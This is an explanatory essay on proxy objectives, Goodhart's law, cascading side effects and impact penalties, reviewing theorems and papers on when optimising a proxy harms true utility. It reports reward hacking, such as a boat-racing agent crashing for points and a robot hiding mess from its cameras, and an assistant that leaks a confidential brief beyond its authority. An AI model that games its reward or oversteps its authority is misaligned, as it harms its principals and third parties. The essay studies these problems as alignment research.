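# Can an AI system's objective stay a reliable proxy for the interests it serves when its side effects spread?

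## Proxy objectives, side effects and how effects spread

A proxy objective is the measurable goal that designers give an AI system in place of the interests it should serve. A video site may want its viewers to spend their time well, but set its ranking system the goal of raising watch time. In formal models, true utility is how good a state of the world is for those interests, including everything that nobody has written down. Designers hope that the proxy and true utility will rise together, and they often do, at least for a while. The proxy can fail because of unmentioned features, which matter to true utility but do not appear in the proxy objective. An action can damage one of these features without lowering the system's score, and that damage can cause more damage elsewhere. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can specify an objective that remains a reliable proxy under those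 conditions, and about what to do if nobody can.

### Why designers settle for a proxy

The simplest reason an AI system's objective is only a proxy is that people care about too many attributes of the world to list them all for a machine. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) calls the task intractable, given the limits of engineering and human thought. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the same premise and extends it to objectives that a system learns from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people choose between pairs of outputs, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and developers train the system to score well by the network's predictions. Nobody has to write this objective by hand, but it is still an approximation built from a finite number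 of choices, so Marklund and colleagues treat it as a proxy too.

Designers also use proxies because the real objective can take too long to evaluate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. They cannot get that judgement for every training example, so they use something easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

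An optimiser, meaning any procedure that searches for whatever scores highest on its objective, will sacrifice a feature its objective leaves out whenever doing so raises the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation site whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more work to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Because user attention and screen space are limited, the model requires the squares of the four quantities to add up to no more than 100.

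On those terms, the best possible ranking has 5 of each, for a true utility of 20. The ranking with the highest proxy score has about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two. Moving from the best ranking to the highest-scoring one raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 but cuts true utility from 20 to 14.1. Proxy failure means that true utility falls while the proxy objective still rises, and it can happen without a bug or a misunderstanding of the instructions. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start the example from a chronological or random ranking instead, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly, so a designer who checked only the early results would have seen an improvement.

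Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and apply it to targets in general.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In the regressional variant, a high score on an imperfect measure partly reflects error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for error. This happens with any inexact measure. The extremal variant occurs when strong selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it can tolerate. In the causal variant, the intervention itself changes the relationship. For example, enough windmills in one area will slow the wind that the builder's model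 counted on, even if the model was right at first. The adversarial variant involves other agents with their own goals. The standard example is the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

### Side effects and loopholes

A side effect is a change that an action causes and that is neither the task's aim nor needed to achieve it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares two cases. In the first, a robot has to get from one point to another as fast as possible, and it will break a vase if it takes the shortest path. In the second, a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both robots destroy something irreversibly, so irreversible damage alone does not make something a side effect. The broken vase is a side effect because the robot could have walked around it and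 arrived slightly later, whereas the omelette could not be made without breaking eggs.

Deciding whether damage is "needed" means judging how much effort avoiding it is worth. A two-second detour is plainly worth making to save a vase and a two-day detour probably isn't, but people will disagree about detours in between.

A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it. But the robot might also short out electrical sockets or damage the office walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every possible disruption. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the system may cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves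 and a disturbance tends to move things away from that arrangement. This argument doesn't show that any particular side effect is harmful.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) distinguishes between observing an effect and recognising it as undesirable. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that anyone minds scratches, so better sensors alone would not solve the problem. Many side effects also do not interfere with the assigned task, and these are typically difficult to identify at design time.

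Reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, is a different failure from a side effect. Suppose the cleaning robot is rewarded when it sees no mess in the office. It could knock over the vase to clean faster, a side effect that the score doesn't count, and the office would still end up clean. Or it could hack the reward by covering the mess with material its cameras can't see through, which would earn it a high score for a dirty office. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that learned to play the boat-racing game Coast Runners and found that it could score more by repeatedly crashing into point-giving objects than by finishing the race.

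Marklund and colleagues observe that most reported cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective afterwards. But the work they cite for the first point dates from 2015 to 2019, before agents with access to email, files and payments were common. Someone also has to notice a problem before designers can fix it. Anyone watching the boat can see that it isn't racing, but a side effect can be easy to miss when the system does its task perfectly well.

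### Whose interests count

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, true utility belongs to a principal, the user, designer or company the system acts for. Commercial systems usually have several principals. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists Anthropic, the operators who build products on the models, and the end users as principals. Everyone else the system affects is a third party.

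A model with one principal doesn't account well for third parties, because a loss to them lowers true utility only if the principal cares about it. Amodei and colleagues noticed this problem and wrote that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. They added that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes.

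In an everyday example from Gabriel and colleagues, a lawyer tells an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant does not recognize that only the in-house team should see the brief, and breaches privacy by sending it to others. It has completed the task as worded but exceeded its scope of authority, meaning the actions that its principal has permitted, expressly or by implication. A human colleague would probably have understood this limit without being told.

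OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses the narrower phrase "scope of autonomy" for an understanding between user and assistant. It covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the assistant must stop and ask. The listed side effects include spending money, sending emails, deleting files and handing work to another agent, and the assistant is told to prefer methods that disturb both users and non-users as little as possible. Agents need some such boundary because, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges, they have to fill in details that their instructions leave open. OpenAI states in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect it.

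### How effects spread

Each side effect discussed so far has been a single event. Many side effects spread, and how they spread matters for any attempt to control them.

Some effects appear only after a delay. In one case that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues consider, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks when it reaches the end, so a check made right after the action finds the vase intact. Other effects spread widely without causing harm that anyone could trace to them, so the amount of change in the world is a poor guide to the amount of harm. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, raised the case of a butterfly whose wingbeat changes all the weather on Earth a year later. He suggested to Krakovna that this probably shouldn't count as a side effect, whereas deliberately causing a hurricane to hit an important city should. Krakovna agreed that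 a useful measure of impact probably has to contain some information about what humans care about.

A cascade is a side effect that causes further effects, so its total size depends on whether each round is smaller or larger than the last. The closest example in Amodei and colleagues is a feedback loop in advertising. An algorithm that shows popular ads in larger type makes them more popular still, so an ad that gets a brief burst of clicks can become permanently dominant. This loop runs through the proxy the algorithm counts, which is clicks, so an engineer who looks at the click figures has some chance of spotting it. If a loop runs through a feature that the objective omits, it does not show up in any score.

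The following illustration is invented, numbers included. A video site changes its ranking in a way that brings viewers a benefit of 5 and makes the comment section slightly more hostile, a harm of 1. Some friendly commenters leave. The section gets worse without them, and more people leave. Let each round of harm be r times the last, where r is the growth factor of the cascade. After n rounds the total harm is

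1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

| Growth factor r | Harm after 1 round | Harm after 4 rounds | Harm after 30 rounds | Benefit of 5 minus harm after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.4 | 9.6 | −4.6 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 4.6 | 164.5 | −159.5 |

The first round is the same in every row, and someone who counted only the first four rounds would approve the change in all three cases. Over 30 rounds, the change is worth making only when r is 0.5. The harm overtakes the benefit in the fifth round when r is 1.1 and in the seventh when r is 0.9.

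A cascade that shrinks can still do net harm, as the middle row shows. For any r below 1, the total harm levels off at 1/(1 − r). That limit reaches 5 when r is 0.8, so a cascade with r between 0.8 and 1 eventually dies away but does more harm than the change was worth. Small errors in r can also cause large errors in the estimated total. The second round of harm is 0.9 in one case and 1.1 in the other, a difference that a noisy survey of commenters could easily miss, but the totals differ by a factor of about 17.

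In real cascades, r will not stay constant. Moderators step in, or everyone inclined to leave has already left, so no harm grows by a tenth each round forever. Side effects can also be good, and a small kindness would multiply in the same way.

The field seems to have no standard term for an objective that stays reliable under these conditions. Manheim and Garrabrant, for example, name four ways a proxy can fail but don't give a term for one that keeps working. Here, the working term "stable proxy" means a proxy on which gains remain gains in true utility as optimisation continues and the world changes. A proxy that counts only the benefit to viewers gives the new ranking a score of 5 whatever the value of r, so it fails this standard as soon as the comment section begins to unravel.

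### Five views and three questions

Five views compete over whether a stable proxy is possible and what to do if it isn't.

- No fixed proxy survives strong optimisation, a claim that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and Marklund and colleagues have each proved under particular conditions.
- Designers can make an incomplete objective safe by adding an impact measure, a number for how much an action changes the world or people's options, and using it as a penalty.
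- The objective should stay uncertain and people should revise it while the system is in use, because they often discover what they left out only when they see the results.
- The system should optimise less, since a moderate push on a flawed proxy can produce value that an all-out push would destroy.
- Limits of authority should do part of the work, with the system keeping to what its principals have permitted and respecting third parties whatever its objective happens to be.

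Much of the disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether anyone can predict or measure how an effect will spread, since a penalty on impact needs some estimate of future harm. The second is whether a proxy stays valid once the system has changed people and their surroundings, since revision needs a fixed standard to revise towards. The third is whether models that understand human norms would avoid the harm anyway, which would make all five views somewhat less urgent.

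## The view that no fixed proxy survives strong optimisation

The bluntest of the five views is that any fixed proxy objective will fail if a system optimises it hard enough. The view applies when designers choose an objective once and then leave the system to pursue it. It is compatible with a flawed proxy doing some good at first, as in the recommender example.

Much of the later argument starts from the model behind that example, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used to prove two theorems.

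### The model and the first theorem

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. More of a feature is always better, so true utility goes up whenever one number rises and the others stay put. The model has four other parts:

- Each state has a cost that rises with every feature, and only states within a fixed budget are feasible. On a recommendation site, the budget might be the users' attention.
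- Each feature has a lower bound. A feed can't be less diverse than the same video over and over.
- The proxy objective rises with each feature it counts and ignores the unmentioned features.
- An optimiser moves the world through feasible states and eventually gets the proxy as high as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell otherwise treat the optimiser as a black box. It doesn't have to be clever or hostile, and it can take any route through the feasible states.

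Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. Suppose the optimiser has settled and one omitted feature, such as community well-being, is still above its minimum. Lowering it a little would leave the proxy score unchanged and free some resources, because a higher level of any feature takes more resources. Those resources could then be used to increase a feature the proxy does count, such as ad revenue, which would raise the score. So the optimiser had not reached the highest score, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled. The same argument works for every omitted feature.

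The proof uses no facts about what people value, so it also covers proxies that merely correlate with the goal, as the philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Suppose a school cares only about understanding but rewards only test scores, because the two have correlated in the past. If the two compete for the same teaching hours, optimising test scores strongly enough will drive understanding to its minimum, because the proxy leaves it out.

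The first theorem doesn't yet show that anything bad happens, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. The minimum might be tolerable, or the gains elsewhere might outweigh the loss.

### The second theorem

To get from "minimised" to "bad", they add a condition called compactness. Ignoring the lower bounds for now, the condition is that for every level u, the states that are within budget and that people would rate at u or better form a compact set. In a space of this kind, a set is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you either run out of budget or reach a state people dislike.

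The second theorem applies to any proxy that leaves out at least one feature and any level of true utility, however low. Given compactness, there is a threshold such that, if an unmentioned feature can fall below it, an optimiser that fully maximises the proxy ends with true utility at or below that level. The converse also holds: without compactness, there is some proxy that an optimiser could maximise while true utility kept returning to a decent level.

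The theorem holds because the optimiser has to keep lowering something else to keep raising the features in the proxy. The losses continue as the gains run out, so past some point each further gain is worth less than what is lost.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true utility gained per unit of resources used to increase it. Diminishing returns, where every feature's sensitivity never rises and shrinks towards zero as the feature grows, are enough to ensure compactness if two conditions hold. Utility and resource use must both be sums of separate terms for each feature, and the resources needed per unit increase in any feature must never approach zero. Diminishing returns are so common that the second theorem at first looks very general.

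### A worked example

Neth gives a version with only two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y. Neither feature can go below 0, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,

so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the unit before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a true utility of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

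Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a true utility of 6. On the route below, one of many it could take, the optimiser first spends the unused budget and then starts to reduce y.

| x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step, but true utility rises only once, almost to the best possible level, and then falls well below where it started. The last step has the worst trade-off, losing one unit of beauty to gain 0.08 of happiness.

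The optimiser ends in the same corner if it starts from (2, 2), where true utility is 4. True utility in the corner is 4.25, so this time people end up slightly better off. Whether true utility falls along the way depends on the path. If the optimiser spends the spare budget first, true utility rises to 6 and then drops to 4.25. If it moves in a straight line to the corner, true utility never falls.

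The result in this second case depends mostly on the lower bound on y. If y could fall to −1, the final true utility would be about 3.3, and the small gain over (2, 2) would become a loss. If y could fall to −100, it would be about −96. However far y falls, x can't exceed 4.32, because that value uses the whole budget.

### Two objections to compactness

Neth thinks that compactness is the wrong explanation of proxy failure, for two reasons that pull in opposite directions.

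One problem is that it's too weak. The example satisfies compactness, yet an optimiser that starts from (2, 2) leaves people better off. The second theorem guarantees harm only if some unmentioned feature can fall far enough, and in a real case perhaps none can. So a designer who knows that returns diminish still doesn't know whether to expect harm.

The other is that it's too strong, because it excludes any true utility with a floor. If things can only get so bad, then at some level u every state counts as good enough. The set in the definition then contains everything within budget, and it stretches off to infinity because features can fall without ever breaking the budget. To show how odd this is, Neth replaces x + y with

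1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾),

which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all the states exactly as before. Optimising x still leads from (3, 3) to a corner that people like less, but compactness no longer holds.

The second objection counts against using the theorem to explain ordinary proxy failure, where a metric makes things moderately worse. It doesn't count against the theorem as mathematics, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when losses can be arbitrarily large, and they can't be if true utility has a floor.

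Compactness can also fail in cases where a proxy works well. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. A unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x but adds twice as much true utility. Putting as much of the budget as possible into y therefore maximises both the proxy and true utility, wherever the lower bounds are. A proxy can safely ignore a feature if the features it counts always add more true utility per unit of budget.

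### Two weaker conditions

In place of compactness, Neth proposes two conditions about balance. Minimal Balance requires at least one unmentioned feature to be above its minimum in every feasible state that maximises people's true utility. By the first theorem, the optimiser ends with every unmentioned feature at its minimum, so it can't end in one of those states.

Neth defends this by imagining the features as parties bargaining over a fixed pot of resources, with the proxy representing only some of them. A fair settlement would be unlikely to leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing. But failing to reach the best possible state is a weak objection, since almost nothing people do reaches it.

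Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. By the first theorem, the optimiser ends in one of those states, so people end up worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. In the two-feature example, the best state without any beauty has a true utility of 4.25. Unlike compactness, Actual Balance therefore sorts the two cases correctly, since it holds at (3, 3), where people start with 6, and fails at (2, 2), where they start with 4.

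Neth also defines two measures of the loss from using a proxy. The ideal proxy loss is the difference in true utility between the best feasible state and the state the optimiser ends in, about 2.4 in the example. The actual proxy loss is the difference between the starting state and the final state, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). If working out and maximising true utility would use up less than 2.4 units of utility, it would be better than using the proxy.

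These conditions require weaker assumptions about true utility. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states. Neither depends on how much better one state is than another, so a reader who doubts that anyone can put a number on the value of a world can still accept them.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, though. The first theorem establishes that every unmentioned feature will hit its minimum, and the condition is simply that this would be worse than today. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the condition holds in a given case. In Neth's example, a philosophy department maximises its publication count. The condition seems likely to hold there, because it's hard to believe that any number of papers would make up for all of them being worthless. It also fits the argument by Amodei and colleagues that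 people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves. It seems much less likely to hold where things are already going badly, because there is less to lose.

"Worse than today" may also be the wrong comparison. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent's results with a baseline, the value of what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. The baseline can be well above the starting point because people go on improving things in the meantime. In the paper's toy example, a person slowly moves a marker across a grid towards a spot they like. Leaving the marker where it is has a value of about 4.1, and the person's own further progress adds 3.7, for a baseline of 7.8. An agent that achieved 6 would improve on the starting point but still do harm, because the person would have done better without it.

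Their other reference point is the value of a world unrelated to what people want, which is 0 on the grid. They grade a catastrophe by how far the result falls from 7.8 towards 0, which measures how much of what people have built up the agent undoes. On this scale, a robot that knocks over a vase does some harm but is far from causing a catastrophe. Neither of Neth's conditions distinguishes that harm from a catastrophe.

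### Proxies that mention every feature

A proxy that includes every feature, which is an obvious response to the theorems, can still have the wrong weights. Neth notes that the Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model doesn't cover such proxies.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) address this gap in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They find a condition under which a catastrophic proxy exists even though it responds to every feature people care about. By "catastrophic" they mean that the expected true value falls to the worst possible level as optimising power grows without limit, whatever the starting point or kind of optimiser. Their value functions are bounded above and below, so Neth's complaint about unbounded utility doesn't apply.

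Their simplest result concerns a world with finitely many states. Designers have tested the agent's values against human values and know that the two disagree on at most a certain share of states. If people regard no state as perfect, and don't value all states equally, then a single state of disagreement is enough to let a catastrophic proxy through. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches, which gives four possible settings:

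| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings, but a strong optimiser will still choose the setting that leads to the crash. Designers can easily check four settings one by one, but thirty switches have over a billion settings, and the designers would have to rule out an error in every one.

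The result is less bleak if people regard some states as perfect. A proxy is then catastrophic only if it underrates all of those states and overrates a terrible one, so the designers can tolerate more disagreement. The result is worse in a continuous world, where a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the test is.

These results show what kinds of error a test could miss, but they don't estimate how likely such errors are. An error in one setting out of a billion leads to disaster only if it gives a terrible setting the top score, which would be rare if training scattered its errors at random. But a strong optimiser searches for the highest score wherever it is, so a low average error gives the designers little reassurance.

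In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues count the bits of information about their preferences that designers would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe for a highly capable agent. They argue that, under the conditions they assume, the number is impractically large. If the objective is learned from human choices, that number sets a minimum size for the dataset. The argument applies only to objectives that score outcomes, not to those that score the agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people.

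Marklund and colleagues argue that the danger comes from competence. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as it did before. If it acts at random, it will struggle to write even one change that the engineers accept. Only a very capable agent could do serious damage while pursuing a slightly wrong objective. An early version of their work defined catastrophe by what a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would bring about. They reject that definition in their later paper on catastrophic performance because it depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious.

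Neth argues that designers can't avoid the problem by giving an AI system coherent preferences instead of a written objective. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as preferring a to c if they prefer a to b and b to c, acts as if they were maximising some utility function. A system with coherent preferences would therefore act as if it had an objective, even if nobody wrote one down. But a perfectly coherent system could still kill everyone unless its preferences were about the right things, and designers would still have to specify those.

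### Systems that miss the objective they were given

So far the optimiser has always pursued exactly the proxy that its designers chose. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that real training doesn't achieve even this. They call the belief that a trained model satisfies its objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and they break the shortfall into three errors:

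shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent every possible function. Estimation error arises because developers train on a finite and often biased sample of the world. Optimisation error arises because they stop training before reaching the best settings. None of these errors can be negative, so they can't cancel out, and the assumption is false if any of them is above zero.

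Estimation error matters most for the argument because it changes what the system learns to pursue. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image classifier trained on photographs of insects in natural settings. The insects usually appear among leaves, so the classifier learns to associate foliage with insects and can fail when an insect appears elsewhere. The designers' objective was fine, but a different objective fit the sample equally well.

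They then connect both gaps, between the intention and the objective and between the objective and the trained system, to recent mathematics on Goodhart's law by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka. In this work, a candidate system's proxy score is its true value plus an error. When an optimiser keeps only the candidates with extremely high scores, the result depends on whether those scores tend to come from extreme value or extreme error. If extreme values are more common than extreme errors, further optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case true value falls without limit. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka proved this for particular families of probability distributions.

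Maier and colleagues conclude that developers can't locate a proxy's breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody can measure how the proxy's errors are distributed. That seems right. They also call the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves open. This claim is harder to accept, since someone who expects the worst can't know the error distributions either.

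The three errors also don't all push the outcome in the same direction. A system that hasn't finished optimising its proxy has an optimisation error, but by the reasoning of the first theorem, it may also have left unchanged some features that the proxy omits. Maier and colleagues note that developers often stop training early on purpose, and they propose limiting optimisation, a remedy discussed in a later section.

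### Where the theorems stop

The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell establish where an optimiser ends up in the long run, but not how fast it gets there. Neth concedes that nobody can say more without further assumptions about the route, and he quotes Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. He adds that it would be foolish to rely on the long run being far off, given how much optimisation goes into AI systems and how widely companies deploy them. Both points are fair, but a result about the limit doesn't help a designer decide whether to run a ranking system for another month.

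The first theorem also assumes that lowering any feature frees up resources for the others. This is often false, because features support each other. If a comment section turns hostile and viewers leave, watch time falls too. Maximising watch time would then favour keeping the comment section civil, even if civility isn't part of the objective. It wouldn't if the people harmed aren't viewers, or if viewers put up with the hostility and keep watching. So the assumption is most realistic for third parties, whose losses rarely show up in anyone's metrics.

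The model also assumes that the optimiser can reach every feasible state, which most real systems can't. A video recommender, for example, can't drive soil quality to its minimum. Neth accepts that a lack of control might prevent proxy failure, but he thinks it unwise to assume that such limits will always hold. Systems that can use more tools and act in more places will fit the model better than a recommender does.

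For harms that spread, the largest omission in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is time. Features change only when the optimiser changes them, so stopping after the first step would preserve the early net gain. In the previous section's cascade, the harm kept growing with no further action by the system, and with a growth factor of 0.9, later rounds turned the early gain into a loss.

A proxy can fail under weak optimisation if side effects spread, and the theorems neither predict this nor rule it out. Spread can also make outcomes better than the theorems predict, because moderators and others have time to push back between rounds. Maier and colleagues discuss systems that change the environment they learn from, but leave this out of their main argument because they consider the research too preliminary.

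The theorems apply only to fixed proxies. In the same model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who keeps revising the proxy can do much better under certain conditions.

### Do human agents cause unbounded losses?

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people have always relied on imperfect agents, such as servants and stewards, with mostly tolerable results. He is responding to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which powerful systems pursuing easily measured goals come to steer society in place of human intentions. The objection also applies to the theorems, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present their model as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone else to act in your interest.

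Economists have studied two problems with relying on an agent. Agency rents are the extra rewards agents can get because the principal doesn't see everything they know and do. Agency failure means the principal gets less of what they wanted. Hanson expects both to grow roughly in line with the activity, so a principal whose agents do twice as much would lose about twice as much to these problems and still come out ahead.

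Hanson adds that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, in effect infinitely smart, and still find modest losses. In this literature, factors such as hidden actions, noisy information and easy coordination between agents make agency problems harder, but greater intelligence, with everything else equal, does not. Hanson asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be better off with stupid ones. He thinks the burden of argument lies with anyone who claims that AI is radically different.

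The main reply is that these models assume away the problem in dispute. In most of them, the principal knows every action the agent could take and is unsure only about which one it took, or how hard it tried. Such a principal can't be surprised by an unforeseen kind of harm, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a principal who can't list everything that matters. Economists have written very little about principals who are less capable than their agents, so Hanson's child monarch is close to the case the literature leaves out. Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce whatever contract the parties sign.

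A defender of Hanson can answer that real employers overlook things all the time, and that if these oversights regularly led to ruin, economists would have noticed and built models to explain it. This is a reasonable point about human agents, and it is consistent with the second theorem, which guarantees large losses only where unmentioned features can fall a long way. A dishonest steward can strip an estate, but rivals, courts and the steward's own need for a functioning country limit the damage. Those limits act as lower bounds on the unmentioned features, and in the two-feature example a lower bound of 0 turned a loss into a small gain.

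We can't tell from the record of human agents whether similar limits would hold for an AI agent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has described a hypothetical machine that is asked to reverse the acidification of the oceans and does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Contracts with human engineers have never needed to forbid this, partly because an engineer couldn't do it and partly because the engineer needs the oxygen too.

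## The view that an objective can be made safe by penalising impact

Supporters of impact penalties accept that designers will always leave something out of an objective. They propose subtracting a general penalty for changing the world from the system's reward for its task. Russell's hypothetical ocean-cleaning machine would then be penalised for using up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen, even if its objective didn't mention oxygen.

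### If the unmentioned features stayed put

The simplest argument for this view is a short result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Suppose the optimiser must keep every feature the proxy omits at its starting value, and that the proxy equals true utility when those features are at their starting values. The proxy and true utility then agree in every state the optimiser may enter, so any gain in one is an equal gain in the other.

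In Neth's example, where happiness and beauty both start at 3, an optimiser that can't change beauty has to stop when it has used up the spare budget. True utility then ends at 6.58 instead of falling to 4.25.

This guarantees an improvement on the starting point, but not a good outcome. If the world starts without any beauty, the same rule keeps it that way, and true utility can't rise above 4.25.

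The hard part is holding the features constant, because designers who can't list everything that matters can't list everything the system should leave alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult, and they note that early research tries to avoid the problem by limiting changes to the world as a whole. But the world also changes without the system, as when people eat food or rearrange furniture, so a rule against change has to separate what the system did from what would have happened anyway.

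A strict rule would also forbid most useful work. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a ban on irreversible change would stop a robot from making an omelette however much anyone wanted one. They use a penalty instead:

total reward = task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline.

The baseline is the state or course of events from which change is measured, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, the robot breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty, but walks around the vase because the reward for saving time is smaller than the penalty for breaking it.

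### Relative reachability

Earlier methods penalised an agent for losing the ability to return to its starting state. This penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this.

They first define how reachable one state is from another. If the best route from state x to state y takes n steps, then

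R(x; y) = γⁿ,

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. (If chance affects the route, R is the average of γⁿ under the best plan.) R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A broken vase that takes a while to mend therefore still costs something.

The penalty compares the agent's current state c with the baseline state b, across all |S| possible states of the world:

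deviation = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0).

For each possible state s, the formula takes the drop in reachability, treats any rise as zero, and then averages the results.

In an invented example, a robot is in a room with ten squares and one vase, which is either intact or broken, and γ is 1 so that only permanent losses count. The room has 20 possible states. Breaking the vase makes the 10 states with an intact vase unreachable, so the deviation is 0.5. In a room with more vases, breaking one still gives 0.5, breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking three gives 0.875.

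The penalty rises with the amount of damage, as the measure's designers intended. But each extra broken vase adds half as much as the one before, and the tenth adds only about 0.001, because the formula counts arrangements of the whole room and every breakage halves the number still possible. This pattern is wrong for a cascade, where much of the harm comes in later rounds. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value most, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That might correct the pattern, but it would also require some of the information about human values that the penalty was supposed to do without.

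### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by goals instead of states. Besides its task, the agent has a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to carry out. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing for one step. Then

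penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale.

Suppose that a factory robot has three auxiliary goals, on which it could earn 10, 20 and 10 after doing nothing. After spilling paint, it could earn 10, 12 and 8. The penalty is 0 + 8 + 2 = 10 and the scale is 40, so the ratio is 0.25. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used by default, the spill costs the robot about 0.17. (The rewards in this example are invented.)

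Turner and colleagues argue that an agent's ability to pursue unrelated goals is relevant to harm because different goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint hinders every goal that requires a clean floor, and breaking a machine prevents it from making any of its products. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a varied set of goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers meant, which they may give it only later. In their experiments, the auxiliary goals assigned random rewards to states, and five of them were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Relative reachability is a special case of this approach in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state.

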